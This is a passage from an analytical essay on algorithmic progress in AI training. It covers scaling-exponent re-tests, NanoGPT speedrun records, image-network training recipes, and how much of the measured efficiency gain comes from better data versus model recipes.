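Small budgets would partly explain the low success rate in re-tests if many rejected ideas had steeper curves, but the available evidence doesn't support this for most ideas. Gundlach and colleagues compared an early and a modern Transformer that differ in four components, and found exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. They conclude that individual changes of this kind hardly affect the slope.

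Re-tests at more than one size gave mixed results. The promising changes that Zhao and colleagues trained successfully at both sizes gave bigger gains at the larger one, though these were measured against a single baseline run. As size increased, Muon's advantage shrank, and models with HybridNorm no longer trained at all.

A small change in slope can matter. Between a test at 10^18 FLOP and a run at 10^23, a 1% steeper exponent adds about 12% to the gain, a 5% steeper one adds about 70%, and a 10% steeper one nearly triples it. The 1% difference is about the smallest the fits can detect, and missing it would matter little. The larger differences should be visible without a huge run if researchers test at several sizes. The hypothetical method with a gain of 0.8× at 10^17 FLOP would show 0.5× at 10^15 and 0.64× at 10^16. The two extra runs would add 11% to the compute used for the test, and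 the steady rise would be a reason to try a larger run.

Laboratories don't necessarily work this way. Sanderson and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who described in 2025 how researchers pick ideas that seem to work at small scale, then try them at medium scale, then in larger experiments. A method that loses at small scale is never tried at medium scale, even if its gains would grow quickly with compute.

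Growing compute budgets may eventually correct such mistakes on their own. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would now beat the LSTM by so much that its value would be obvious. An idea whose gains rise steeply with compute therefore becomes easier to find as budgets grow. That argument applies only to ideas that somebody tries again after an early failure.

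Nobody knows how many such ideas remain. One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes the two slope changes as a sign that a third could transform the field. Another replies that the other improvements have been modest and may already show diminishing returns. Both commenters rely on two cases, one of which corrected a mistake.

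## The case that many small improvements add up

A hundred changes that each raise training efficiency by 1% compound to a 2.7× gain, which matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for a year of progress in language models. Zhao and colleagues would have recorded all hundred as failures, because the noise in their test is equivalent to a gain of about 1.3×. If researchers can find enough changes of this size and tell them from noise, progress can be fast without a breakthrough like the Transformer or larger budgets.

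### Old image networks with new training recipes

Early evidence comes from image recognition. After 2015, researchers published many networks that beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but they usually trained them with newer methods than those used to get ResNet-50's score. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) kept ResNet-50 nearly unchanged and refined its training with a smoother learning-rate schedule, slightly softened labels, training images blended from two photographs, and other changes. Top-1 accuracy rose from 75.3% to 79.3%, and no single change added a full percentage point.

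Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) did the same for a 200-layer ResNet in *Revisiting ResNets* and published the accuracy after every step.

| Step, added to all the steps above it | Top-1 accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| original recipe, 90 epochs | 79.0% | |
| smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| running average of the parameters | 79.1% | +0.3 |
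| softened labels | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| skipping random layers during training | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| random distortions of the images | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| dropout in the last layer | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| less weight decay | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| a unit that rescales each layer's channels | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| small changes to how the network shrinks the image | 83.4% | +0.5 |

The training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points (73%), and the changes to the network itself, in the last two rows, account for the rest. Two of the steps lowered accuracy at first. Longer training made the network fit the training images too closely until Bello and colleagues added measures to prevent this, and dropout hurt until they reduced the weight decay. Someone who tested longer training on the original recipe alone would have rejected it.

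Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, raised the accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4% by changing only how it was trained. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, an image Transformer that uses a similar number of operations and reaches 81.3%. A modern training recipe alone raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8%, closing about half of the gap. About a dozen design changes, most of them small, then raised it to 82.0%.

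Some of this accuracy came from extra compute, since the best recipes ran for 300 to 600 epochs instead of 90. But the recipe from Wightman and colleagues that used the least compute reached 78.1%. It ran for 100 epochs on smaller images, which took little more than half the operations of the standard run.

### How the NanoGPT speedrun works

For language models, the best record of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. It started from a program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published in 2024 to reproduce the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. On eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the program took 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training, drawn from a large collection of filtered web pages called FineWeb. Contestants try to reach the same loss on the same hardware in less time.

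*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) contains the rules and the record log. Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text, but they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. Changes that only make the software faster are exempt from this test.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
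| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | tuned learning rate, rotary positions |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| October 2024 | 15.2 min | squared activation, QK-Norm and two other changes |
| November 2024 | 8.2 min | extra connections between layers, a cap on output scores, a gentler start for Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | attention over longer stretches of text, with a faster library |
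| January 2025 | 2.99 min | five changes by six people |
| October 2025 | 2.35 min | a variant of Muon |
| January 2026 | 99.3 s | a table of vectors for pairs of tokens |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | a correction to the output of attention |

The May 2026 record is 33 times faster than the starting point. In early 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors.

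### How large the individual gains were

The log lists the training time before and after each of the first 40 improvements, the last of which dates from October 2025. Together, they made training almost 20 times faster.

| Gain over the previous record | Number of records | Combined gain | Share of the total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× or more | 4 | 4.0× | 46% |
| 1.1× to 1.3× | 5 | 2.0× | 24% |
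| 1.05× to 1.1× | 9 | 1.8× | 20% |
| under 1.05× | 22 | 1.4× | 10% |

If gains in time count like gains in compute, Zhao and colleagues' test could have detected only the four records in the top row. The gains from the other 36 were too small for it to distinguish from noise, but together they multiply to a speedup of almost 5×. This supports the view that re-tests miss a lot of real progress.

The table gives less support to the idea that tiny gains account for most of the progress, since the 22 smallest records contribute only a tenth of the total. But three of the four largest records combine several changes, so the gains per idea are smaller than the gains per record. The record that cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, for example, includes four changes. Of the four largest, only the move to longer stretches of text is close to a single idea.

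METR used an AI model to help sort the records by how original the idea was. Records rated shallow or moderate, such as tuned settings and newly released libraries, together gave a gain of about 21×, out of 31× in total at that point. The deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Even a shallow idea can bring a large gain. Switching to the faster attention library, which METR put in this group, cut the time by 30%.

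One timed run uses only about 11 GPU-minutes, so contestants can repeat it many times and detect small gains. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set the May 2026 record. They ran the previous record's code ten times, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0014. Cutting the training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 raised the loss by 0.0038. The random variation of one run is therefore equivalent to changing the number of training steps by about 0.8%, and comparing ten runs against ten measures a difference to within about 0.4% of the steps.

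Errors can still slip through. Records 22 to 25 changed only the software, so nobody had to test their loss, and later tests found that at least two of them reached 3.281 instead of 3.28. Jordan thinks an unrelated change to the code caused this, and he left the records in place. Judging by how loss varied with the number of steps in the students' runs, a difference of 0.001 in loss corresponds to about 0.5% of the training time, which is more than the 0.4% that records 23 and 24 each gained.

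### Fewer operations or faster software

Training time can fall because a run needs fewer operations or because software keeps the chips busier, but only the first counts as efficiency progress. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed. That number fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything else, including faster software, made training only about 1.1× faster between 2024 and 2026. Much of the saving comes from training on less text. Karpathy's program trained on 10 billion tokens, and the October 2025 record used 0.73 billion.

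Karpathy's program already used fast software, so software may have mattered more before 2024. Gundlach compares the roughly $50,000 that OpenAI's largest GPT-2 cost to train in 2019 with the $672 that Karpathy spent to reproduce it in 2024. Allowing for cheaper chips and fewer operations leaves a factor of about 2.25 for faster software. Gundlach says the inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the true gain from software could be negligible or quite large. According to METR, Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707× on fixed hardware since 2019, while Gundlach estimates a 75× reduction in cost. But both find that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

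Gundlach's own figure is 1.61× a year, which spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The rate is almost 6× a year if the gain in the same log is measured from the start of the contest. The longer period is fairer, because the starting program reproduced a 2019 model and the first contestants were mostly catching up with the field. METR found that only one of the first 20 records, Muon, introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Of the total gain, techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0× and invented ones 1.6×.

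The speedrun rate of 1.61× a year is about half of Ho and colleagues' 2.7× on a log scale. It is close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach and colleagues' earlier experiments imply for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. That agreement is partly luck, because the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× for 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, compared with 6.77× at the speedrun rate. Gundlach suggests that the contestants tuned their methods too closely to one task and that the experiments missed some innovations.

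### Whether small gains multiply

The gains in the record log always multiply to the total because each new record builds on the one before. An idea that overlaps with an earlier one fails to set a record. The log therefore can't show whether gains measured separately would combine fully, and Gundlach and colleagues' result of 7.9× instead of 21.7× suggests they often don't.

Some entries suggest that improvements overlap. After contestants had added many connections and lookup tables, they were able to remove one attention layer in December 2024, the first feed-forward layer in September 2025 and the first attention layer later that month. The Yale students found the same overlap in their failures. For example, they let the model learn how sharply each attention head should focus, which other parts of the recipe already controlled. Within 200 steps, every head had returned to about the existing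 setting.

Two improvements can also seem to overlap when they don't. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) added a table of 251,520 learned vectors, one for each group of token pairs, and cut the record from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. The table seemed to make unnecessary an earlier trick that mixed a little of the previous token's vector into each token's vector. Another contributor removed the trick and reported faster training, but withdrew the claim after more runs and blamed one lucky run. ClassicLarry had already tried the removal and seen the loss jump in one run out of five.

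The students' winning idea shows that a small gain is still possible in a recipe that already has many improvements. Part of what each attention layer adds to the running total only repeats information the total already contains about the current token. The students first subtracted this part completely in three layers, but the loss stayed just above 3.28. They then let each attention head learn how much to subtract, starting from zero, and extended the change to six layers. This added 36 parameters and lowered the loss enough to remove 30 training steps. The extra computation used up about two-thirds of the time saved, leaving a gain of 0.6 seconds.

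In their view, a replacement for an existing component has to beat something experts tuned for months, while an addition only has to beat having nothing there. If they are right, an idea's chance of success depends partly on whether it adds something missing, and published replacements for well-tuned parts will fail more often than their quality would suggest.

### Whether speedrun tricks work in larger models

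Jordan, who founded the contest, agrees that some of its methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. But according to the same README, that cap came from Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, so guesses about which methods will fail in larger models may be unreliable.

The contest's second track is a better test because it uses a larger model, with about 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Karpathy's program took 5.8 hours to reach that loss. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the small track's methods and reached it in 29.3 minutes, which is 11.9× faster. The speedup on the small track by that date was 15×. Measured on a log scale, most of the speedup carried over, but the larger model has only about three times as many parameters.

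Jordan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, a scaled-up October 2024 version, matched the largest GPT-2's benchmark score for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program, a gain of 2.5×. At 124 million parameters, the versions from that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, so they only suggest that the gain shrinks at larger sizes. Gundlach compared loss curves at the two sizes and found similar gains at both, slightly larger in the small model.

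Gundlach's colleague Zachary Brown calls some of these tricks "scale-specific" because, unlike scale-dependent gains, they work only near the size they were tuned for. Such a trick would add to the contest's total without improving a laboratory's next model. Special learning-rate adjustments are a likely example, and the table of token pairs may be another. The table gives the model more parameters than training tokens, which would be an odd design for a model trained on trillions of tokens. But ClassicLarry got the idea for the table from a discussion of Engram, a method from DeepSeek, which trains very large models.

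The same effect can hide good methods. The students tried four optimizers that rely on slowly changing averages, and all of them failed. The students think these averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but their run lasted only about 1,450. These optimizers might do better in a longer run.

Some tricks have spread beyond the contest. Muon is the best-known case, and Karpathy has used others in nanochat, a project that trains a small chat model cheaply. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says nanochat can now beat the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks after 3 hours of training, for about $73. The original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost has fallen by a factor of 600 in seven years. Dividing by Gundlach's 11-fold fall in the price of computing leaves an efficiency gain of about 55×, or 1.8× a year. That includes gains from better training text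 as well as the speedrun tricks.

These tests make it likely that most of the gains survive a tenfold increase in model size. But none of them goes beyond 1.5 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

### Whether the gains run out

Progress in the contest has seemed to stop before, and then resumed. The record improved by about 40% a month until January 2025, then by only 1% a month until July. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the time then fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, largely through changes that nobody had published elsewhere. The record improved by about 13% a month from October 2025 to January 2026, and by about 5% a month from then until May 2026.

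The gains are now small, though. About 40 records between October 2025 and May 2026 cut the time by an average of 1.4% each. The Yale students worked on a couple of dozen ideas, including selective attention and a form of hyper-connections, both of which Zhao and colleagues also tested. Most of their ideas made the result worse. The students call the current recipe a "tight local optimum" in nearly every direction they tried.

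ClassicLarry would not take these failures as proof that the ideas don't work. When extending the pair table to three tokens or using several tables brought no gain, ClassicLarry blamed the particular implementation and called negative results in this field "close to meaningless". That may be too strong, because a failed implementation is still some evidence against an idea. But since the implementation may be at fault, a run of failures can't show that the recipe has reached its limit.

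The measured time includes data loading and other fixed overhead, which makes up a growing share of the run now that it lasts only 81 seconds. Gundlach therefore recommends counting operations and tokens. He still thinks several more orders of magnitude of improvement are possible, at least if contestants are allowed to change the architecture more radically.

Progress is much easier at the start, as a new contest shows. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) introduces a pretraining speedrun for models that make predictions from tables of data. The best record is 0.92 minutes, 81 times faster than the 74-minute baseline, and it uses 22 times fewer training datasets. A gain that large reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as the strength of the new methods. Steady progress from small gains may therefore depend on a supply of new, untuned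 set-ups, such as the reinforcement learning stage of current language models.

In a mature set-up where one idea in 24 succeeds and each success brings 0.7%, as in the students' project, a gain of 2.7× a year would take about 135 successes and more than 3,000 ideas. The students could confirm their gain with ten runs of 80 seconds, but a laboratory can't repeat a run of several weeks ten times to check a gain of 0.7%. It has to measure such gains in small models and assume they carry over to large ones.

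## The case that better data explains much of the measured gain

Controlled tests train both models on the same text, so they can't measure gains from better data. If most of the yearly gain comes from better data, architecture ideas can keep failing in re-tests while the compute needed for a given score keeps falling.

### How developers changed their training text

Forecasters usually split AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren (2025) splits that remainder into algorithms and data, and argues that data accounts for much of it. According to Beren, few new methods had a large effect from 2022 to 2024, and developers mostly trained bigger models on more and better text, with almost unchanged architectures.

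Early models learned from nearly unfiltered web pages, while newer ones also learn from synthetic data, which is text written by another model, often mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites where models practise using a browser. Beren estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had about $1 billion in revenue in 2025, most of it from the big laboratories.

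Beren's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which does far better on benchmarks although its architecture and training set-up are almost the same. Beren attributes the difference to more training text that is also much closer to what the benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure this. Beren compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in average human IQ scores over the twentieth century, because scores can rise when test-takers grow up better prepared for the test.

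This evidence is suggestive, but it can't measure how much data contributed. Qwen3's larger volume of text also means more compute, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. Laboratories' spending shows that they value expert data, but they may buy it to teach skills that web text doesn't, regardless of its effect on compute. Beren admits that the evidence is informal and suggests a direct test that trains old and new recipes on old and new text with the same compute.

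### Seven recipes crossed with seven text collections

Patel and Han ran a larger version of that test in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages selected from a scrape of the whole web using far more elaborate filters.

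They trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At a fixed budget, a larger model can be trained on less text, so they tried several sizes for each combination and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. They also searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and text per parameter, then fitted a formula to set the other learning rates. For OLMo 2 they used the rates its developers had published. Every run used the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens.

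Researchers can't use loss to compare models trained on different collections, because some text is harder to predict. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. To calculate a gain, they took the score a model reached when trained on the older text with a given amount of compute, then found the least compute needed to match it with the newer text. If that takes 10^19 FLOP with the old text and 8.3 × 10^17 with the new text, the gain is 12×.

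| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Yearly gain | Error range | Gain over six years at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection only | 1.51× | 1.45×–1.57× | 12.0× |
| Model recipe only | 1.24× | 1.19×–1.29× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | 1.49×–1.65× | about 15× |

Patel and Han divide 12.0 by 3.7 and conclude that data brought 3.24 times more efficiency than models did. On a log scale, data brought only 1.9 times as much as models, or about two-thirds of the total gain. A recipe gain of 1.24× a year is consistent with a high failure rate, since four or five successful ideas a year, each adding 5%, would produce it.

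Months before Patel and Han, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave a rough guess close to their split. It divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from faster software, 5× from better learning methods and 8× from better data. On a log scale, data accounts for 56% of the combined gain from learning methods and data.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

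If the data and recipe gains were independent, together they would make about 44×. The measured joint gain is about 15×, and the top of its error range is only about 20×, so the credit each gets depends on which is counted first. If the new text comes first, it contributes 12×, and the new recipes add only 1.25×. If the new recipes come first, they contribute 3.7×, and the text adds about 4×. Data therefore accounts for between 52% and 92% of the log gain, which is more than the recipes in either order, but only slightly more when data is counted second.

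Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two effects as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the text, and this explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% comes from interactions and noise, and one run per combination isn't enough to separate them.

An 88% fit is weaker support than it looks. If the explained variation divides in proportion to the squared log gains, the text accounts for about 69 of the 88 percentage points and the recipe for about 19. The unexplained 12 points are small next to the text's share but more than half the recipe's. Effects that add in benchmark scores also need not multiply in compute savings. The new text alone would match the old result at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and the new recipes may save less at that budget than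 the 3.7× they save at 10^19.

The results for the years in between show how much the choice of test matters. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think most of that material doesn't help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding benchmark might well have reversed the order. The GPT-NeoX recipe's ranking also depended on the test, since it scored below GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

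Patel and Han had to extrapolate the curves to estimate the gains for the Pile and GPT-NeoX, so those two numbers are unreliable. The totals of 12.0× and 3.7× compare only the first and last years, so they don't depend on those gains. Learning rates are a bigger worry for the totals. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty for recipes to exceed their error range, because they tuned little besides learning rates.

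### Larger models and other measures of data quality

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better data at no more than 3×, compared with Patel and Han's 12×. They took their figure from published work, considered it highly uncertain and left it out of their total. It rests largely on *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which held the training code and settings fixed and changed only the text. At budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other, but the collection that Li and colleagues built had a claimed gain of 10×. The 3× and 12× figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first describes the spread among common web collections and the second compares a collection from 2025 with one from 2019.

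Li and colleagues started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 baseline experiments. Changing details of the filter that selects pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. The best filter was a simple classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words, trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad pages. Their model beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

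Ideas about data fail too. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were little help in choosing training text. RefinedWeb, which contains only filtered web pages, also beat two collections that add hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia. Better data could explain much of the measured gain even if data researchers succeed no more often than architecture researchers, because their few good ideas may have improved efficiency more.

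A more serious objection is that clean text may matter less for large models. Junk text uses up capacity that a small model needs for learning from useful text, but a large model has enough for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, which usually works worse than training once on a larger, dirtier collection. Patel and Han raise this objection to their own result, and add that leading models are trained on up to 100 times more text than the most compute-efficient amount. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

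Li and colleagues partly answered this by comparing ten ways of choosing text at several model sizes. The scores of 7-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 0.4-billion-parameter models and at 0.98 with those of 2.8-billion-parameter models. Their largest runs used almost 600 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. Text that works well at small scale therefore usually works well at larger scale, at least up to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. But the correlations show only that the methods rank similarly, so the compute saved by better text could still shrink as models grow.

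At large training budgets, the newer collections help because they are bigger, even if their better filtering brings less. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 58 billion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times.

These gains may also run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from Common Crawl, and better selection can only help so much, even if a program could easily test new filters. They didn't test synthetic data or new text from experts, which are the main ways to go beyond the existing web.

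### The compute behind distilled and synthetic data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of Beren's case, because both can greatly reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given score. Much of that reduction comes from leaving out the compute spent on the larger model that produced the training data. Suppose last year's best model took 10^24 FLOP to train. This year the developer trains a much better one with 10^25 FLOP and has it write textbooks and worked solutions. A small model trained on that material with 3 × 10^22 FLOP matches last year's best.

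The usual estimate compares last year's training compute of 10^24 with this year's 3 × 10^22 and finds a gain of 33×. If we also count the large model's compute, reaching the same score took ten times more compute this year than last year. If a hundred small models learn from the same large model and we assign each a hundredth of its compute, the gain is about 8×. The 33× gain applies only to someone who already has the large model's outputs.

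Hidden compute can't explain all of the measured gain. Some estimates try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that hidden compute is large enough. But Ho also notes that the best models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than gains that grow with compute do.

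The fast estimate by Ho and colleagues is harder to attribute to better data than the later estimates, because it is based on loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Practice questions that resemble a benchmark should raise the benchmark score much more than they lower that loss. Their fit did attribute most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but Ho calls that breakdown weak evidence.

### Model changes that make larger runs possible

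Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they warn against reading their result as proof that it mattered little. As models, passages and groups of chips grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Better placement of normalisation, better starting values, mixture of experts and FlashAttention all help with this. Few of these problems arise at the scale of their experiments, which used at most 10^19 FLOP, though their version of GPT-3's recipe did have sudden gradient spikes on the Pile.

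A compute-equivalent gain can miss an optimizer's effect on how far training can scale. In the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues, AdamW was only a modest, scale-invariant improvement on plain gradient descent. But they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent on batches of more than 128 passages. At 128 tokens per passage, that is about 16,000 tokens per batch, compared with 25 million or more in NVIDIA's tests of Muon. A developer limited to such small batches could not spread a run over thousands of chips, so the largest models would take far too long to train.

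If the old method stops improving, or fails to train beyond a certain size, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Patel and Han's 3.7× therefore measures how much compute six years of new recipes save on a run that the 2019 recipe could also complete.

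## Whether the explanations add up to the measured total

Estimates of yearly progress range from about 1.3× to 16×, so they can't all measure the same thing. The table compares the main studies. Where a study reports only a total, the table gives the constant yearly rate that would produce that total over the study's period.

| Study | Period | Training compute | Baseline | Measure | Gain from model changes | Gain from data | Yearly rate |
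|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | enough to match AlexNet | AlexNet | image accuracy | 44× | same data for all | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 2012–2023 | 10^16 FLOP | LSTM | loss | 20× | same data for all | 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | LSTM | loss | 3,360× | same data for all | 2.1× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | under 10^19 FLOP | GPT-2 small | loss | about 30× | same data for all | 1.6× |
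| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText | ten benchmarks | 3.7× | 12× | 1.57× (both) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | growing | fitted trend | loss | not separated | not separated | 2.7× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | recent models | growing | Llama models | 38 benchmarks | not separated | not separated | 6× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | growing | first model at each score | ten benchmarks | not separated | not separated | 16× |

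Zhao and colleagues are missing because they never trained one model with all their winners, so their re-test gives no total to compare.

### Rates at fixed and growing budgets

The rates from 1.3× to 1.7× all come from small budgets or a fixed, low level of performance, while those of 2.7× and above all come from finished models, whose budgets grew over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about 5× a year for the largest models.

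The two rows for Gundlach and colleagues show the effect of the compute budget most clearly, because they cover the same ideas, period and baseline. Using an earlier version of their results, Forethought found that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, but every 7 months when budgets grew as they did historically.

Patel and Han's 1.57× a year and the speedrun's 1.61× agree less than they seem to, because only Patel and Han's figure includes better data. With the data fixed, their recipes improved 3.7× in six years, while the speedrun's rate would give 17×. The speedrun figure is probably too high, because contestants tuned their methods to a single model size and a single target. Patel and Han's may be too low, since they say that some parts of the newer recipes, such as the extra normalisation in OLMo 2, help mainly at larger scale.

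Their joint rate is also far below Ho and colleagues' 2.7× per year, which would compound to about 390× over six years instead of 15×. Part of this 26-fold gap comes from the baseline, because Ho and colleagues' period includes the switch to the Transformer, and GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

Scale could explain the rest. Patel and Han picked the best model size for every budget, so none of their runs repeated the Kaplan mistake, and OLMo 2 has no mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the Kaplan correction at 3.7× for a 2023 budget, and one study that Forethought cites estimates the gain from mixture of experts at 7× for a similar budget. These multiply to 26×, which matches the remaining gap. The exact match is luck, though, because estimates for mixture of experts run from 2× to 20×, which puts the product between 7× and 74×.

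The higher rates since 2023 need an additional explanation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics questions as much as about 10× more training compute would have. Spread over two years, one such gain multiplies the annual rate by 3.2, enough to raise it from 2.7× to about 8.5×.

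Differences between companies may contribute too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits improvements in benchmark scores into scaling, progress that all companies share, and company-specific factors. In its comparison of models that became smaller at nearly constant performance, shared progress and company-specific factors contributed about equally. If the same split held for MIRI's 16×, only 4× a year would be shared progress.

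### The 6.5× that Gundlach and colleagues leave open

For language models up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for 3,360× of the 22,000× training efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. That is 81% of the gain on a log scale, which leaves a factor of 6.5× unexplained.

The size of the gap depends on the starting year. Gundlach and colleagues quote the trend as 2.83× a year. At that rate, a 22,000× gain takes 9.6 years, but 2012 to 2023 is eleven years. Over eleven years the trend would reach about 93,000×, and the gap would be 28× instead of 6.5×. The 6.5× is right if both totals start around 2014. Starting later doesn't reduce the 3,360×, because all the gains in it date from 2017 or later.

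There are many ways to close the 6.5× gap. Gundlach and colleagues left out estimates from the literature of up to 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers, which together make up to 5×. Raising the estimate for mixture of experts from 2× to 7× would add 3.5×. Using Patel and Han's 12× for data would overshoot, bringing the explained total to about 40,000×. The total would also overshoot if the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were a quarter larger than measured.

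But some of these candidates are weak. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes attributes the 1.68× to an unrealistic comparison, in which a tokenizer built on English text was used for many languages. He cites a test in which Karpathy's nanochat tokenizer compressed text 0% to 15% better than GPT-2's. Data is also a doubtful candidate, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, while Patel and Han measured their 12× on benchmarks.

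The 22,000× may also be too high. If selection bias inflated the trend and the true rate were 2× a year, the total after 9.6 years would be only about 780×, and the gain Gundlach and colleagues account for would be four times too large. The explanations can therefore reach the measured total, but they could just as easily reach a much larger or smaller one.

### The same models measured against two baselines

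Gundlach and colleagues found that yearly rates of progress also depend on the baseline. They consider a developer that trains a Transformer with mixture of experts every year and changes only its budget. In their calculation, the gain over a dense Transformer is always 2×, so progress is 0% a year, but the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year because the LSTM's curve is flatter.

The table assumes a hypothetical first-year gain of 1,000× over the LSTM and a budget that grows 4.1× a year, the average that Gundlach and colleagues use.

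| Year | Budget | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 3 | 17 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 4 | 69 | 4,330× | 2× |

Both columns are correct, but they measure effective compute in different units. The developer's effective compute grows 6.7× a year (4.1 × 1.63) in units of LSTM compute and 4.1× a year in units of Transformer compute. According to the fitted curves, reducible loss falls by about 12% for both an LSTM given 6.7 times the compute and a Transformer given 4.1 times the compute. A forecaster who applied the 6.7× to the Transformer's steeper curve would wrongly predict a fall of 16%.

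Whether to call this growth algorithmic progress is partly a matter of words. The Transformer did make every later budget more productive, and someone who had kept using LSTMs would have gained much less from the same spending. But nobody in the example has a new idea after the first year, and reaching last year's loss takes exactly as much compute this year as it did last year, so efficiency progress is zero. The case against calling the growth algorithmic progress seems stronger, especially for forecasting, because the 63% would drop to zero at once if the developer's budget stopped growing.

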